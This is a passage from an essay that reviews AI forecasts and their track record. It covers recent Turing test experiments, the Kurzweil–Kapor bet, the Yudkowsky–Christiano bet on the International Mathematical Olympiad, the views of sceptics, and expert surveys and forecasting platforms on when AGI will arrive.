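In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang, and judges chose it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without this persona, judges chose it 36 percent of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They chose GPT-4o, also without a persona, 21 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, so we can learn little about a system's abilities from a low score on this test.

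In a follow-up with 15-minute conversations, judges mistook GPT-5 with a persona for the human in 59 percent of games. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, objected to any time limit because Turing never set one. They ran 37 games without a limit, and 36 of the judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. They also ran the comparison Turing proposed, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges were right in only 16 of the 37 games in that comparison, so a machine that matched the men would have to fool judges more than half the time.

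Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed. Their own data give this little support, since game length did not significantly affect whether the judge was right. Their choice of model may matter more. They used GPT-4-Turbo, which dates from 2023, and told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a test in Finland with a newer model and longer games. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human correctly in the end, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers gave the model the same description of the game that the players received and had it write its own instructions,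 rather than writing a persona for it. Bergen had told his university that models could seem human but might not be able to work out for themselves what that required, and this result counts against that view. The sample is small, though, and the figures are statistically compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time in a larger experiment.

The Finnish judges also explained each of their 178 guesses. Many took slang and missing commas as signs of a human, and guesses based on language were wrong much more often than right. Questions about memories and feelings worked slightly better. Questions about bodily and sensory experience, which Kapor expected to expose machines, did not help at all, but judges relied on these for only 14 guesses. An earlier test among rock climbers fits Kapor's argument better. The model got the facts and slang of climbing right but could not talk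 convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

| | The bet | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each contestant | 5 or 15 minutes for both | No limit; 14 minutes on average | 30 to 100 minutes per game |
| Judges | Three, appointed by a committee | Students and paid online participants | People at a university, without computer scientists or philosophers | Volunteers from a university database |
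| Humans per machine | Three | One | One | One |
| Outcome | Open until the end of 2029 | Passed with a persona | Failed | Passed |

None of these experiments met the terms of the bet. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 85 percent chance that a machine would meet them by the deadline, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kurzweil could still lose on a technicality. A commenter on the prediction-market question *AGI When?* argues that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. That seems too strong, since a page of instructions was enough for GPT-4.5 to pose as a person for five minutes. However, doing so for two hours with a determined judge would be much harder.

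If Kurzweil wins with a language model, Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge will look weak, because the machine will have learned mostly by reading.

### Yudkowsky's dates and the Mathematical Olympiad

The target dates Yudkowsky set around 2000 for a self-improving AI (2005, 2008 and 2010) all passed without one. His 2021 date for hardware was more accurate. In that year the fastest supercomputer performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about twenty times Kurzweil's 2002 estimate for the brain. But Yudkowsky was wrong about software. No AI had taken over the research, so the explosive growth he had imagined did not begin.

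He has made few forecasts since then that anyone can score. The clearest concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In early 2022 he and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, estimated the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano put it at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* also gives his 4 percent estimate that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

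Google DeepMind came close to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, when its systems solved four of the six problems and reached the silver standard. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that general language models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Neither company's model solved the hardest one. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, without tools or the internet.

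Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted both equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is a small advantage. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely, so AI improved faster than either expected. Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. With one more problem of intermediate difficulty, AI might have missed the gold medal.

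Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40 percent. The result supports early dates in general, but not Yudkowsky's old view that builders who don't understand intelligence would need vastly more computing power. The winning models were trained networks, and nobody had a theory of how they found their proofs.

### What the sceptics said builders would need

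Allen and Greaves were right that brain science would move slowly. Kurzweil expected researchers to know the brain's basic principles by about 2030, but they still can't reproduce the full behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. Allen and Greaves also thought AI research was not improving exponentially, but the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has since grown roughly exponentially. Their main claim, that the singularity will not arrive by 2045, remains untested.

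Other sceptics of the time expected a much longer wait. Kurzweil first gave the date of 2029 in 1999. RIA Novosti quotes his recollection, which is hardly neutral, that Stanford then held a conference of about a thousand people, who thought a century was more realistic. In 2012 Hanson described asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human level in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Progress in language, mathematics and programming has since been much faster, so the old rate would have been a poor guide to those subjects.

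Hanson's view of what an AI would need has held up better than Yudkowsky's, since language models draw on a great deal of human content. His doubt that one project would race ahead has also held up so far, as several companies have stayed close together. Yudkowsky, however, was talking about a later stage, when AIs improve themselves.

It is harder to judge whether insight or computing power mattered more. The image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 combined existing methods with faster chips, which fits Hanson's view. But researchers in 2008 might have got further with the design of the transformer than with today's chips and no new ideas, though nobody can test this.

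Deutsch gave no date for his claim that AI needs a new philosophy, so it cannot be proved wrong by a particular date. Armstrong and Sotala classify it as a claim about the whole field, separate from forecasts of when AI will arrive. To refute it, someone would have to build human-level AI without the new philosophy. The same is true of the strong version of the objection in general. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI cannot be tested yet either.

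### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Expert opinion is a weak substitute for results. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts have been unreliable at predicting when AI will arrive and generally too confident. Surveys can still show whether most researchers agree with critics who call early forecasts naive.

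The survey result that critics cite most often comes from a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Most respondents were academics, and all had chosen to take part. The question did not specify what counts as a current approach. A researcher who thinks that networks need a better form of memory could answer "very unlikely" and still expect engineers to find one by trial and error. So the result counts against the view that scale alone is enough, but it does not show that the same 76 percent think builders need a theory of intelligence.

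Forecast dates vary widely with the wording of the question. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For a similar question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. A year earlier, the question about tasks had produced a date of 2060. Only about 15 percent of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part, and they answered before most of today's leading systems existed.

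The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median respondent saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so these experts are more sceptical than the date alone suggests. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

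On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, the medians are earlier. In late July 2026, they were August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900. The first question requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on school mathematics and language tests, and play a video game. The second also requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and to assemble a model car using a robot. A system could do nearly all intellectual work and still fail because it can't assemble the car, so the 2032 date partly reflects what forecasters think about robotics.

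None of these questions is about whether builders need a theory of intelligence. To find out what researchers think of the objection, surveyors would have to ask them whether they expect human-level AI to arrive before such a theory, and whether they mean a theory of intelligence in general, of the brain, or of trained networks. The date alone does not show whether someone who answers "2050" is waiting for a theory, cheaper computers or better robots.
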